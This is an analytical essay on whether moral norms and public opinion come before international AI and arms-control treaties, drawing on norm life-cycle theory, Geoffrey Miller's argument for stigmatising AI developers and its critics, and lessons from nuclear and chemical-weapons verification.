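# Social norms and public opinion as drivers of international AI agreements

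## What a norm is, and how to tell whether it came before a treaty

Arms control agreements limit which weapons states may develop, hold or use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls these agreements the exception, because states usually compete in military technology without agreed limits. States have nevertheless agreed to lasting bans on some weapons, and diplomats, researchers and campaigners now propose similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI).

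Scholars disagree about what leads to such agreements. Some credit informal norms and public opinion, arguing that people come to see a weapon as wrong and governments then bind themselves. Some writers on AI go further and argue that moral stigma must precede any effective law. Others reply that governments write rules for their own reasons and that disapproval develops afterwards. Norms and treaties may also both result from something else, such as a weapon having little military use, without either causing the other.

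### From a private attitude to a treaty

Poison gas illustrates the difference between an attitude, public opinion and a norm. A schoolteacher who finds gas repellent has an attitude toward it. Public opinion is the distribution of such attitudes across a country, which polls measure. Neither is a norm, because a norm requires people to expect something of one another. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". For gas, the actors are states and their armies. The norm exists once officers expect other armies not to use gas and expect blame if their own army uses it.

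The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow on two conditions, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains. The conditions are an empirical expectation, which is a belief about what others will do, and a normative expectation, which is a belief about what others think one ought to do.

People can therefore share an opinion without having a norm. Suppose four in five citizens abhor gas, but each thinks the others don't care. Their country has no norm against gas because it lacks common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* also notes that some norms persist even though they are widely unpopular. A poll alone therefore cannot establish that a norm exists.

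A taboo is a norm so strong that hardly anyone considers breaking it, whatever the gain. Military planners who assess whether poison gas would give them a military advantage, then decide against it for fear of censure, are obeying a norm, which would be a taboo if they never considered gas an option.

Law adds a different kind of commitment. If governments jointly declare that they will not use gas but take on no legal obligation, their declaration is soft law. Customary international law is binding even without a written text. It arises when states behave consistently over time out of a sense of legal duty, so a customary ban on gas can bind a state that has signed nothing. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have ratified it, meaning accepted it through their own domestic procedures. The Hague Declaration of 1899 on asphyxiating gases, for instance, bound only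 its parties.

States sometimes hold back from using a weapon without a norm against it. CNAS counts tacit agreement as a form of arms control. For example, two armies may both have poison gas but not use it because each fears retaliation. Restraint alone is therefore not enough to show that a norm exists.

For this reason Finnemore and Sikkink keep a norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They look for evidence of norms in what people say. Norms carry a sense of "ought", so people who break them tend to justify themselves, which leaves a record. In the 1990s the United States took trouble to explain why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it would have had no need to do so without an emerging norm against mines. Even a government that only pays lip service to a norm believes that somebody else cares about it.

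### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's article also contains the best-known account of how international norms grow, which they call the norm life cycle. It has three stages, with a threshold between the first and second.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups with strong ideas about proper conduct) try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Through it he promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protected the wounded and those who treated them. Norm entrepreneurs need a platform, either an organisation of their own like this one or a place in an existing one such as the United Nations.

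They also need a frame, which is a way of describing the practice that makes it look wrong. Opponents of female genital cutting won little support while people called it circumcision. Support grew once campaigners called it mutilation and opposed it as violence against women. New norms always compete with older ones. Dunant, for example, had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war.

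The threshold, or tipping point, comes when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink put it at roughly a third of all states, below which tipping rarely happens, and they give two cases:

- Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote by 1930. That had taken more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty.
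- About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, again roughly a third. The article then has 124 states ratifying the Ottawa mine-ban treaty that December, although what most of them did that month was sign it.

The figure is a rule of thumb drawn from past cases. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when they will.

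It also matters which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm's purpose fails without it, or if it has unusual moral standing. Britain and France both produced mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban may have helped set off the rush at the end of the year. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. The norm did not need unanimous support, since it spread without the United States. But mines are cheap and many countries make them. If only two or three states can build a weapon, each of them is critical, and a third of the world's states could renounce it without much effect.

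The second stage, the cascade, begins after the threshold. Persuasion is replaced by what Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation, in which governments and campaigners use praise, censure, sanctions and incentives to bring the remaining states into line. Those states conform partly to look legitimate, abroad and to their own citizens, and partly because they want to belong. Some leaders also conform because they want to think well of themselves.

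Domestic public opinion matters much more before the threshold than after it. Until 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but many later did so with no domestic pressure. If norms about weapons spread in the same way, public opinion matters most in the countries that adopt them first.

In the third stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so familiar that people stop debating it and conform almost automatically. For example, few people today discuss whether armies should spare medical personnel.

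Finnemore and Sikkink argue that, in most cases, an emerging norm reaches the threshold for a cascade only after states have written it into specific international rules or organisations. Written rules define what counts as a violation and give states a procedure for coordinating their disapproval. They allow for exceptions such as women's suffrage, which began to cascade around 1930 with no international rule behind it and only a regional commission in the Americas. It spread in similar ways where no such body existed.

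The standard theory of norms therefore gives little support to the idea that a treaty has to wait for worldwide moral agreement. In the model, campaigners usually come first, then a text, then general acceptance. The article also suggests that, where a treaty exists, its entry into force may serve as a proxy for the critical mass at which a norm can be said to exist. This is convenient for counting norms, but anyone who dates them this way will never find one that came before its treaty.

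### What the critics add

The main criticism of the life cycle is that it runs in one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach the tipping point, but their model has no stage after internalisation. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, made this criticism and observed that scholars had paid far more attention to the birth of norms than to their collapse. That was already changing by then, according to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), who write that the field focused in the 1990s on how norms emerge and spread, and later turned to norms under attack, such as the prohibition of torture.

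García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, revises the life cycle model but keeps its basic structure. She adds regression as a fourth stage, drops the assumption that states comply almost automatically with internalised norms, and argues that states continue to contest them. Krook and True go further and treat a norm as a process whose content keeps changing after it emerges. On that view, it can be unclear whether the norm in the eventual treaty is the same one campaigners promoted.

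Scholars disagree about whether norms die at all. After the United States narrowed its definition of torture during the "war on terror", some declared the norm against torture dead or dying. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue instead that norms can survive a great deal of non-compliance because each belongs to a larger structure of rules, and that what looks like death is usually modification, replacement or obsolescence.

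Much of this disagreement is about how to measure norms. In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) find that scholars judge a norm's strength by its legal character, by compliance with it, by how far states agree on it, or by a combination of these, and often reach competing conclusions as a result. The choice of measure affects any comparison of norms with treaties. If legal character counts towards a norm's strength, every treaty strengthens its norm by definition, and the claim that treaties produce norms would be true whatever the evidence showed.

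### Four questions to ask of any weapon

To avoid these traps one can collect the evidence on condemnation, law, motive and conduct separately:

1. Who condemned the weapon, and when? The answer should distinguish a few early critics from a judgement that governments or publics expected one another to share.
2. What text did governments agree on, and when? Signature, ratification and entry into force can lie years apart. A text may forbid use while permitting possession, and it may or may not bind.
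3. Why did governments sign? Internal papers and negotiating records are better evidence than speeches, since a speech will cite morality whatever the motive.
4. Did behaviour change? The informative cases are those in which the weapon would have been useful and the state could have used it.

The first two answers give the order of events. There are five possibilities, and the examples below are rough placements.

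| Order | What the record shows | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, then treaty | A shared judgement exists before any text | The ancient prohibition of poison, long before the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons |
| Treaty, then norm | The text comes first and people learn to condemn breaches of it | The first Geneva Convention, whose rules the Red Cross afterwards helped states to teach their soldiers |
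| Both together | Support and text develop over the same months | The land mine ban in 1997 |
| Norm without treaty | Condemnation and restraint, but no binding text | Germany's saw-backed bayonet in the First World War; on some accounts, the nuclear taboo |
| Treaty without norm | A binding text that states disregard | Limits on submarine warfare in the early twentieth century |

The cases in the last two rows are open to interpretation. CNAS reports that Germany withdrew the bayonet after hearing that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found carrying it. Those troops evidently considered the weapon unacceptable, but Germany may have withdrawn it only to protect its men. CNAS counts the submarine limits as a failure because states held back at first but stopped doing so once the limits proved impractical in war. Percy and Sandholtz deny that the norm died. They regard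 conduct as a poor guide to whether a norm exists, while CNAS measures success by what states do.

### Why "before" does not show "because"

Even if a norm clearly came before a treaty, it may not have caused the treaty. Norms are also hard to date because they come in degrees. Most weapons have had some early critic, so if one critic is enough to count as a norm, the norm came first for almost any treaty. Researchers therefore need to decide how much support counts as a norm before they look at a case.

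A more serious problem is that a third factor, such as a weapon's low military value, may produce both the norm and the treaty. CNAS argues that states weigh a weapon's horribleness against its military value, and that military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because they are so effective. Many successful bans concern weapons that are not especially useful. States lose little by condemning such weapons or giving them up, and since condemning takes less time than negotiating, the condemnation will tend to come first even where it had no effect on the treaty.

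Gas does not quite fit this explanation. It has real military value, if only because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that restrict their sight, breathing and aim, yet most states have refrained from using it. CNAS attributes this restraint partly to the suffering gas causes and partly to fear of retaliation in kind. It argues that fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, but international disapproval does not. The study draws on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's list of factors behind successful weapons bans, which includes advocacy and public opinion as one factor, but she calls that factor "far from decisive".

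The order of events can also mislead, because the prospect of a treaty can help produce the public outcry that precedes it. Campaigners with limited money target weapons they think they can get banned, and a government that already intends to negotiate may encourage public disapproval beforehand.

Good evidence that norms or public opinion led a government to give up a weapon would be internal papers discussing shame or voters, from a government that wanted the weapon and had little reason to fear retaliation. Such evidence is scarce, but statistics can help where many states face the same decision. *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* (2025) recommends event history analysis, which estimates how a state's chance of adopting a norm at a given time varies with its circumstances, and suggests using the results to choose cases for close study. This method can help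 explain why some states joined a treaty earlier than others. It is less useful for explaining why a treaty came about at all, because there are too few weapons treaties to compare.

Looking only at treaties that succeeded makes all this worse, because it leaves out the campaigns that failed. Suppose that ten weapons treaties exist and public condemnation preceded every one, but that people also condemned forty other weapons that no treaty ever covered. Condemnation then led to a treaty in at most ten cases out of fifty, and a new campaign should expect to fail four times out of five. Finnemore and Sikkink mention a real failure. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful international temperance movement, which never reached a tipping point.

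The records also understate the strongest norms. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that a fully internalised norm is hard to detect because nobody discusses whether to follow it. If no general staff would consider a weapon, there will be few memoranda about it, and perhaps no treaty, since governments seldom negotiate over something that nobody proposes to do.

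## The view that moral stigma must come before effective law

Moral stigma marks an activity and the people who take part in it as tainted. Geoffrey Miller, an American psychology professor, has made the fullest argument that AI agreements depend on stigma. In 2023 he wrote an essay for a contest on the odds of anyone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, by 2043. Miller thought forecasters had focused on the technical difficulty and left out the public's reaction. He expected AI to put people out of work, disgust them through uses such as deepfake pornography, and help criminals commit violence. People might then come to see AI researchers as evil, and the field would lose the resources it needs.

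"Without global moral stigmatization of AI, global regulation of AI is probably impossible," Miller wrote in the essay, arguing that stigma would make regulation feasible. His main precedent was poison gas, which he thought governments found fairly easy to ban once the First World War had turned people against it, though that reading of the history is disputable. He also cited human cloning, which governments banned after it became stigmatised in the 1990s, and American cannabis laws, which loosened as the stigma faded. He complained that work on AI governance had mostly ignored how stigma helps create and sustain agreements.

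In 2023 Miller predicted a backlash without taking a position on whether it would be good, but by 2025 he was campaigning for one. That June, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged people who fear AI to say so openly and to present their fear as a sensible view with wide support. Miller (2025) agreed in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, but wanted them to condemn the industry's leaders, staff, funders and defenders as well.

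His case has four parts:

1. Stigma cuts off the people, money and services that AI companies need, with or without a law.
2. Stigma creates the political support that a law needs.
3. Officials enforce a law against determined offenders only if they believe it is right.
4. Most people are already worried about AI, and lack only the knowledge that they are a majority.

The claim that stigma must precede law depends on the arguments about legislation and enforcement. The other arguments don't show that stigma must come first, because stigma could deprive AI companies of resources even if no government ever acted, and the point about the majority concerns how fast stigma could grow.

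### Talent, money and suppliers

Miller expected social pressure to slow AI more than regulation would. He argued that many AI researchers would leave the field if friends avoided them and relatives were ashamed of them, because they are used to admiration and could earn good money in cybersecurity or video games. He also expected investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling to avoid AI. The stigma would spread to parent companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose shares would fall until they closed or sold their AI laboratories. Suppliers, including chip makers, banks and caterers, would also withdraw.

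Some of this has begun, though unevenly. Miller predicted that AI researchers would become undateable. In 2026 the Spanish technology site Xataka, relaying interviews by Wired, described something similar in *En Silicon Valley hay trabajadores de las grandes tecnológicas ocultando a qué se dedican*. A 23-year-old who earned $250,000 a year at the data company Palantir found that women insulted him or stopped replying once they knew his employer. He now leaves out the company's name and tells dates that he works in artificial intelligence, which for him was the more respectable answer. A Tesla employee in the same article had to explain that he disagreed with Elon Musk's politics. Neither man had left his job.

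Investors have not pulled out. Big Technology's *AI's Public Relations Emergency*, from May 2026, describes AI companies heading for stock market flotations at valuations of around a trillion dollars. It also describes broad opposition to new data centres, and in Maine only the governor's veto stopped a moratorium on building them. Companies can't expand without data centres, so this opposition constrains them. But people may oppose a data centre near their homes because of noise or electricity bills, without thinking AI research is evil.

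Stigma may also drive out the more careful researchers. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 take the dangers seriously. Those 100 are the most likely to feel shame. If 30 of them leave along with 45 of the other 900, the company keeps more than nine-tenths of its researchers, but the share who take the dangers seriously falls from 10 per cent to under 8. One reason to expect this comes from Miller's own essay, where he observed that fields with a long history of public hostility, such as behaviour genetics, have come to consist of unusually disagreeable and thick-skinned people.

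Miller would not regard the loss as serious. In the debate under his plea, he argued that well-meaning people had spent a decade trying to steer AI companies from the inside, without success. He considers much of the safety work there public relations. Whether stigma helps at this point therefore depends on how much good the careful insiders do. Miller's critics disagree with him more about that than about psychology.

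### Whether legislation needs stigma

Miller thinks legislators struggle to agree on restrictions unless the public already condemns the activity, which is too strong as a general rule. Governments have made treaties on radio frequencies and air traffic without any moral horror about interference. But those rules suit nearly everyone who follows them, and Miller is concerned with rules that somebody has strong reasons to break. Even for such rules, Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle starts with campaigners, usually followed by a written text and then general acceptance. This sequence allows for stigma among early supporters but does not require worldwide stigma before the text is written.

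A commenter called Knight, who argued with Miller in 2025, offered animal cruelty and low pay as counterexamples. He wrote that activists have won laws against cruelty many times but have never succeeded by shaming the people who work on factory farms. He also argued that minimum wage laws raise pay where shaming employers does not. But Knight conceded that moral condemnation is one source of such laws, so his examples are evidence against stigmatising workers and much weaker evidence against stigmatising a practice.

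A dispute over a Californian bill shows how hard it is to judge how moral bluntness affects legislation. The bill, SB 1047, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In the comments on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares, an advocate of plain speaking, said the bill should have addressed the threat of extinction explicitly. He recalled thinking at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might have distorted his memory. Another participant thought a tougher bill would have been easier to attack.

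Moral language can also attach an issue to one political party. In September 2025 Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where the audience of about 1,200 included many Trump administration staff. In his talk, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he said superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He called for strict regulation and treaties, and for "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

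Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, replied that Miller had said he did not want AI to become partisan, but had then presented it as something liberals were doing to conservatives. A liberal who heard this might decide to support AI for that reason. Miller answered that he was fitting the argument to the audience, and would speak to conservatives about the dignity of work and to liberals about inequality. Norm entrepreneurs do this too, and it is ordinary campaigning. But the talk also called the AI industry "our political enemies", and liberals can read it online. A campaign can build a coalition by giving each audience different arguments, but probably not by naming a different enemy to each.

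*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper whose first author is the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, examines attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Such firm opposition would help sustain a ban, because companies could not weaken it by pointing to benefits. It would be less useful in drafting a treaty, where negotiators must decide which systems to prohibit and which to allow. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) raises a similar concern in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, since people who refuse to discuss a technology have little say in its rules.

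### Whether officials must believe in the rule

In the debate under his plea, Miller argued that enforcing a law depends in the end on police and soldiers who are willing to use force. People who build superintelligence illegally would have a great deal to gain and would not give up easily. He argued that officials will not move against them unless those officials "already believe that the regulations are righteous and morally compelling". If that is true, stigma has to come first, at least among the officials. Elsewhere Miller usually makes the milder claim that law and informal norms reinforce each other.

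He also argues in his 2023 essay that if most people thought AGI research evil, they would watch their colleagues and relatives and report anyone doing it, as they would report human traffickers. A government could then enforce a ban without monitoring every computer.

The claim about officials is doubtful as it stands. Customs officers collect duties and inspectors enforce building codes because it is their job, even if they find neither morally compelling. Tax authorities pursue very rich companies for the same reason. Belief can also come after a rule, as when armies taught their soldiers the Geneva rules after governments had signed them. Miller needs to show that AI developers would be harder to police than other wealthy offenders, but he mostly asserts it.

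The argument that stigma encourages informers is stronger. An engineer who reports a secret project may lose her career and her friends. Her salary gives her no reason to take that risk, but she might take it if she believes the project is monstrous.

Neither version settles what happens between countries. No police force has authority over states, so if a government breaks a treaty, other governments must decide whether to impose sanctions or do something more drastic. Zealous police officers in California would not affect that decision. It depends on the attitudes of political leaders, who may share the public's moral views, fear the voters who hold them, or disregard both.

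### A majority that does not know it is one

Miller told Knight that most people already had serious concerns about AI but that this was not common knowledge, and that "the majority needs to know that they're in the majority". Knight thought this might explain why concern about extinction from AI seemed to be both a tiny minority view and a majority view, which had confused him. In a poll he cited, far more Americans agreed than disagreed that the risk deserved priority, yet the idea still sounded like science fiction.

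For example, suppose that 70 of the 100 adults in a town privately think it is wrong to build superintelligence. Each of the 70 will speak out only after seeing a certain number of others do so.

| Number of adults | Private view | Speak out once they see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong | 5 people speaking |
| 20 | Wrong | 10 people speaking |
| 40 | Wrong | 30 people speaking |
| 30 | Not wrong | Never |

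At first nobody is speaking, so no one's condition is met and the town stays silent. A visitor would conclude that hardly anyone minds. Then five campaigners arrive from elsewhere and speak in the square. The 10 boldest residents join them, making 15 speakers. That is enough for the next 20 residents to join, and the resulting 35 are enough for the remaining 40. Now 75 people are speaking, although no resident has changed their mind about AI.

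Information about how many people agree can take the campaigners' place, but only if people receive it together. Suppose each of 100 residents gets a private letter saying that 70 of them agree. Each knows the figure but not whether the neighbours know it, and may go on waiting. If the mayor reads the figure out at a meeting, everyone can see that the others have heard it. Even then, residents will act only if they expect others to, since a neighbour who agrees may still prefer to keep quiet.

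Workplaces may show the same pattern. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt risky. In the same survey, 72 per cent said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. The survey comes from Movchan, a marketing agency, so its results illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence for it.

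Booing produces common knowledge with little effort, because everyone who boos can hear the others. Big Technology describes graduating students booing mentions of AI at the University of Central Florida and Middle Tennessee State University in May 2026. At the University of Arizona, students drowned out Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Semafor's *Meta begins layoffs amid rising AI angst* quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the backlash as "all but unprecedented in its speed". Miller had predicted a backlash over unemployment within 5 to 20 years, and this backlash came after three years.

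However, the students mainly shared a fear for their jobs. People in a crowd can learn that they all dislike AI without agreeing that anyone should stop building it, let alone that the builders are evil. The town in the example is simpler than any real one because all 70 residents hold the same view. If 70 are worried but only 15 would shun a neighbour who works in AI, publicising the true numbers will reveal that only a minority would shun the neighbour. Oldemburgo de Mello found that most people do not oppose using AI, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

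### The moral duel

Knight's main objection was to using moral stigma before a movement has wide support. A campaigner who calls someone evil starts what he called a moral duel, in which onlookers must decide whether the accused is wicked or the accuser is unreasonable. Both lose some standing, which a movement can withstand with 90 per cent support but not with 1 per cent. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, he wrote, social punishment does seem to deter people from eating meat. Where few people share that view, militant vegans who call meat-eaters murderers mainly damage their own cause.

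Another commenter objected that the comparison with meat was unfair, because calling meat-eating murder accuses almost everybody, while condemning the race to superintelligence accuses only the researchers and their funders. Knight accepted this and looked for closer cases, such as nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels. He said campaigns against those had targeted companies, executives and politicians, and had left the researchers alone. On his account, stigmatising researchers is largely untested.

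Miller also replied that most people are already worried. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because onlookers judge by the support they can see. In the town example, suppose the five campaigners call a neighbour at the local AI company a traitor to the species. The group of 20 dislikes the AI project but does not want to be associated with abuse, so its members now wait until they see 20 people speaking instead of 10. The 10 boldest still join, but the movement stops at 15 people, a fifth of its former size, even though 70 of the 100 townspeople are still privately opposed.

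If both arguments are right, they suggest that campaigners should first make the majority visible, using language that worried people are comfortable repeating, and condemn individuals later, if at all. Soares recommends roughly this order, but Miller thinks there isn't time for it. When a critic told him that the word "evil" would polarise people, he agreed and said that the time to polarise was while campaigners still had some influence.

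### Evil people or evil work

Another of Miller's reasons for condemning individuals is credibility. A parent who believes someone is threatening her children denounces that person. If campaigners say that AI companies may kill everyone's children but stay friendly with the staff, he argues, the public will conclude that the campaigners don't mean it.

Several people who share Miller's fears debated this point under his plea. One would tell researchers that their work is evil but not that they are, because calling people evil makes it harder for them to change course. Another said that most staff of the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and that the United Nations might reasonably prosecute them, but he would not call them evil because he did not know their characters. Such strong language shows conviction without calling the staff evil, which weakens Miller's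 argument that only the word "evil" will do.

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, joined the debate and wrote that he was among the people the stigma was supposed to deter and that he doubted it would work. A comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in the thread made him less willing to talk to people who held such views. Even if stigma works mostly on people who have not yet chosen a career, Barak's reaction matters because he takes the risks seriously. If Miller's approach alienates him, it will probably alienate many colleagues who take them less seriously. Soares, whose essay had prompted the plea, tried to move the discussion away from whether AI workers are evil, a question he thought attracted controversy.

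Stigma also needs a boundary. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Miller that he wanted stigma for people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but not for everyone "associated with" AI, such as engineers who work on self-driving cars. Miller, who advises a company that makes AI matchmaking software, largely agreed. It may be hard to keep the public to that boundary. In the moralization study, a single underlying attitude explained people's views of all four uses of AI better than separate judgements did, so people who feel moral disgust at AI may not distinguish a matchmaking app from a superintelligence.

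It is also unclear whether campaigners can control how strong the stigma becomes. Miller insists on non-violence and has said that the stigma should be strong enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so strong that researchers get hurt. One of his supporters replied that nobody could calibrate it that finely.

### A rival that does not share the stigma

A movement that shamed American researchers into quitting would not stop anyone in China. One commenter on Soares's essay said that to calm American fears about China, campaigners would have to promote Soares's forthcoming book as hard in China as they do in the English-speaking world. He added that the Chinese government disapproves of foreigners who try to encourage social movements.

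Miller answered the objection in his conference talk. He said the two countries are racing towards a cliff rather than for a prize. Once both governments see this, he argued, each will want to stop regardless of what the other does, and neither will be tempted to cheat on a global ban.

How far this holds depends on what each government believes. Say a government puts the chance that superintelligence destroys everyone at *p*. It values getting superintelligence first at *G*, and counts destruction as a loss of *L*. If its rival is keeping to the ban, secret work pays when

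(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, cheating pays whenever *p* is below about 9 per cent. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent expects to lose 12 by cheating and will stop, while one that puts it at 5 per cent expects to gain 4.5 and will carry on. Miller's estimate is well over 50 per cent, so he sees no temptation to cheat, but a more sceptical government would.

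His answer does not rely on stigma. Governments that accept the danger stop out of self-interest, whether or not anyone thinks AI developers are wicked. Stigma could matter to the sceptical government, which might hold back if it expected to lose more than 4.5 from being condemned. But nobody abroad can condemn a programme they don't know about. At home, only the few people inside the programme could condemn it, and their country may never have allowed the campaign to start.

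## The view that binding rules and verification come first, and how AI governance scholars rank the two

Writers who put binding rules first start from the problem of secret AI programmes, which outsiders cannot condemn because they do not know about them. These writers want verification, so that each party can check that the others are keeping an agreement, and they want governments to agree in advance on the consequences for cheating. Many of them also doubt that disapproval alone would stop a company or state with much to gain, even one working openly.

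These claims are about what makes an agreement hold, not why governments would sign one, which is the question moral campaigners care about most. Someone could consistently believe that public anger gets a treaty signed and that inspectors make it work. When an author seems to rank law above norms, it helps to check which question they are answering.

### When disapproval is too weak

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that whether a norm can hold by itself depends on what people gain by breaking it. If AI companies are all willing to use the same safety test and only need to settle which one, a norm is enough, because no company gains by switching once it expects the others to use a particular test. If each company would earn more by skipping the test whatever the others do, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma,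 and a norm without penalties tends to collapse. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect powerful AI to look more like the prisoner's dilemma, because it could bring both profit and military strength.

They test the idea on the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms met in California during a moratorium on the research, agreed on safety measures that shaped the field's later standards, and went back to work. But the moratorium was temporary from the start, and the scientists themselves were the keenest to end it. Professional disapproval also doesn't restrain people whose rewards come from outside the profession, and the Asilomar approach did not prevent the later birth of gene-edited babies. When AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference, they produced a list of principles but no concrete measures to contain risk.

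Social pressure sometimes works. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. Decades later, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and Google let the project lapse. Geoffrey Miller hopes stigma will produce results like this. But Google could afford to lose one contract. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such pressure would be far too weak against a technology that could make its inventor extremely rich or shift the balance of power between states. They compare AI researchers to the European workers who marched for international solidarity in May 1914 and for war three months later. The comparison is loose, but it is a fair warning against expecting researchers to put a professional norm above their country.

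A small calculation shows how condemnation, penalties and inspection fit together. Suppose a government would gain *G* from secretly building a forbidden system. Other governments have a probability *q* of detecting it, and if they do, they impose a cost *S*. The government keeps to the agreement if

*q* × *S* > *G*.

Let *G* be 50, with the other numbers invented for illustration.

| Response to cheating | Cost to the cheat (*S*) | Chance of detection (*q*) | Expected cost | Result |
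|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | 20 | 100% | 20 | Cheating pays |
| Condemnation and trade sanctions | 200 | 10% | 20 | Cheating pays |
| Condemnation and trade sanctions | 200 | 50% | 100 | Cheating does not pay |

Condemnation alone fails here even when exposure is certain. Sanctions also fail if the government expects only a 10 per cent chance of detection, but they start to work once that chance passes 25 per cent.

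Norms can still make up for weak inspection if public outrage changes what governments do. If voters abroad are outraged enough to make their governments double the sanctions to 400, any chance of detection above 12.5 per cent is enough to deter cheating.

The calculation also leaves out governments that would never consider *G* because a taboo binds them. Advocates of verification can accept that such taboos exist and still object that a government can't see whether its rival has one.

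### A club with norms of its own

Emery-Xu and colleagues give norms a larger role once only a few states have the technology. They model their arrangement, NPT+, on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under NPT+, a few leading states keep the most powerful AI, stop it from spreading, and agree, formally or informally, on how to use it. Other states get compensation, such as access to AI systems over the internet without possessing them.

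Norms of use are easier to maintain in a small club, because with few suspects the other members can work out who broke a rule. Members could also show each other their military doctrines, which reveals less than letting others inspect the weapons. Export controls on AI chips would do much to keep outsiders out, and governments can monitor goods crossing a border without inspecting what happens inside a country.

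These norms would develop from dealings among governments, and the case for them doesn't rest on public support. Public opinion enters the discussion mainly through the Asilomar conference, whose planners thought it should inform their standards but not dictate them. Critics have faulted the conference for this ever since.

NPT+ would not satisfy Miller, because the club's members could keep developing AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would be enough only if the temptation to take dangerous risks falls as the technology matures. With nuclear weapons, the temptation fell once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate. Extra warheads then added little, so the two countries could agree to limit their numbers. If each advance in AI continues to tempt states to take dangerous risks, the leading states would have to limit their own development. Emery-Xu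 and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They conclude that it is too soon to say which kind of regime is most feasible for AI.

### Trusting what a rival can check

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why weak verification encourages cheating. A government has less fear of being caught, and others are less likely to stop its cheating in time. It also worries that others will cheat first, and this worry can destroy an agreement that every member would prefer to keep.

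The effectiveness of inspections depends heavily on what inspectors may look at. Under its original agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the NPT, concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the world found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under these agreements. Baker reports a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, so the binding rule they had accepted did not deter them from trying.

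After Iraq, many governments signed Additional Protocols that let inspectors search for undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure under this stronger system. But he counts only Iran as pursuing a weapon while under such a protocol, so the system has been tested very little.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also calls verification essential. It examines the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear forces, the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms exports. It presents the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, since the convention has no inspections and a vast Soviet weapons programme went undetected under it.

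In several of these cases, inspection also failed to secure compliance. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, and investigators later found that it was still using the weapons. The treaty's members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. Russia itself stopped the inspections under New START, the latest of the START treaties, in 2022. Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments must then decide whether to accept the consequences of responding. In the calculation above, inspection raises *q* but does little to raise *S*.

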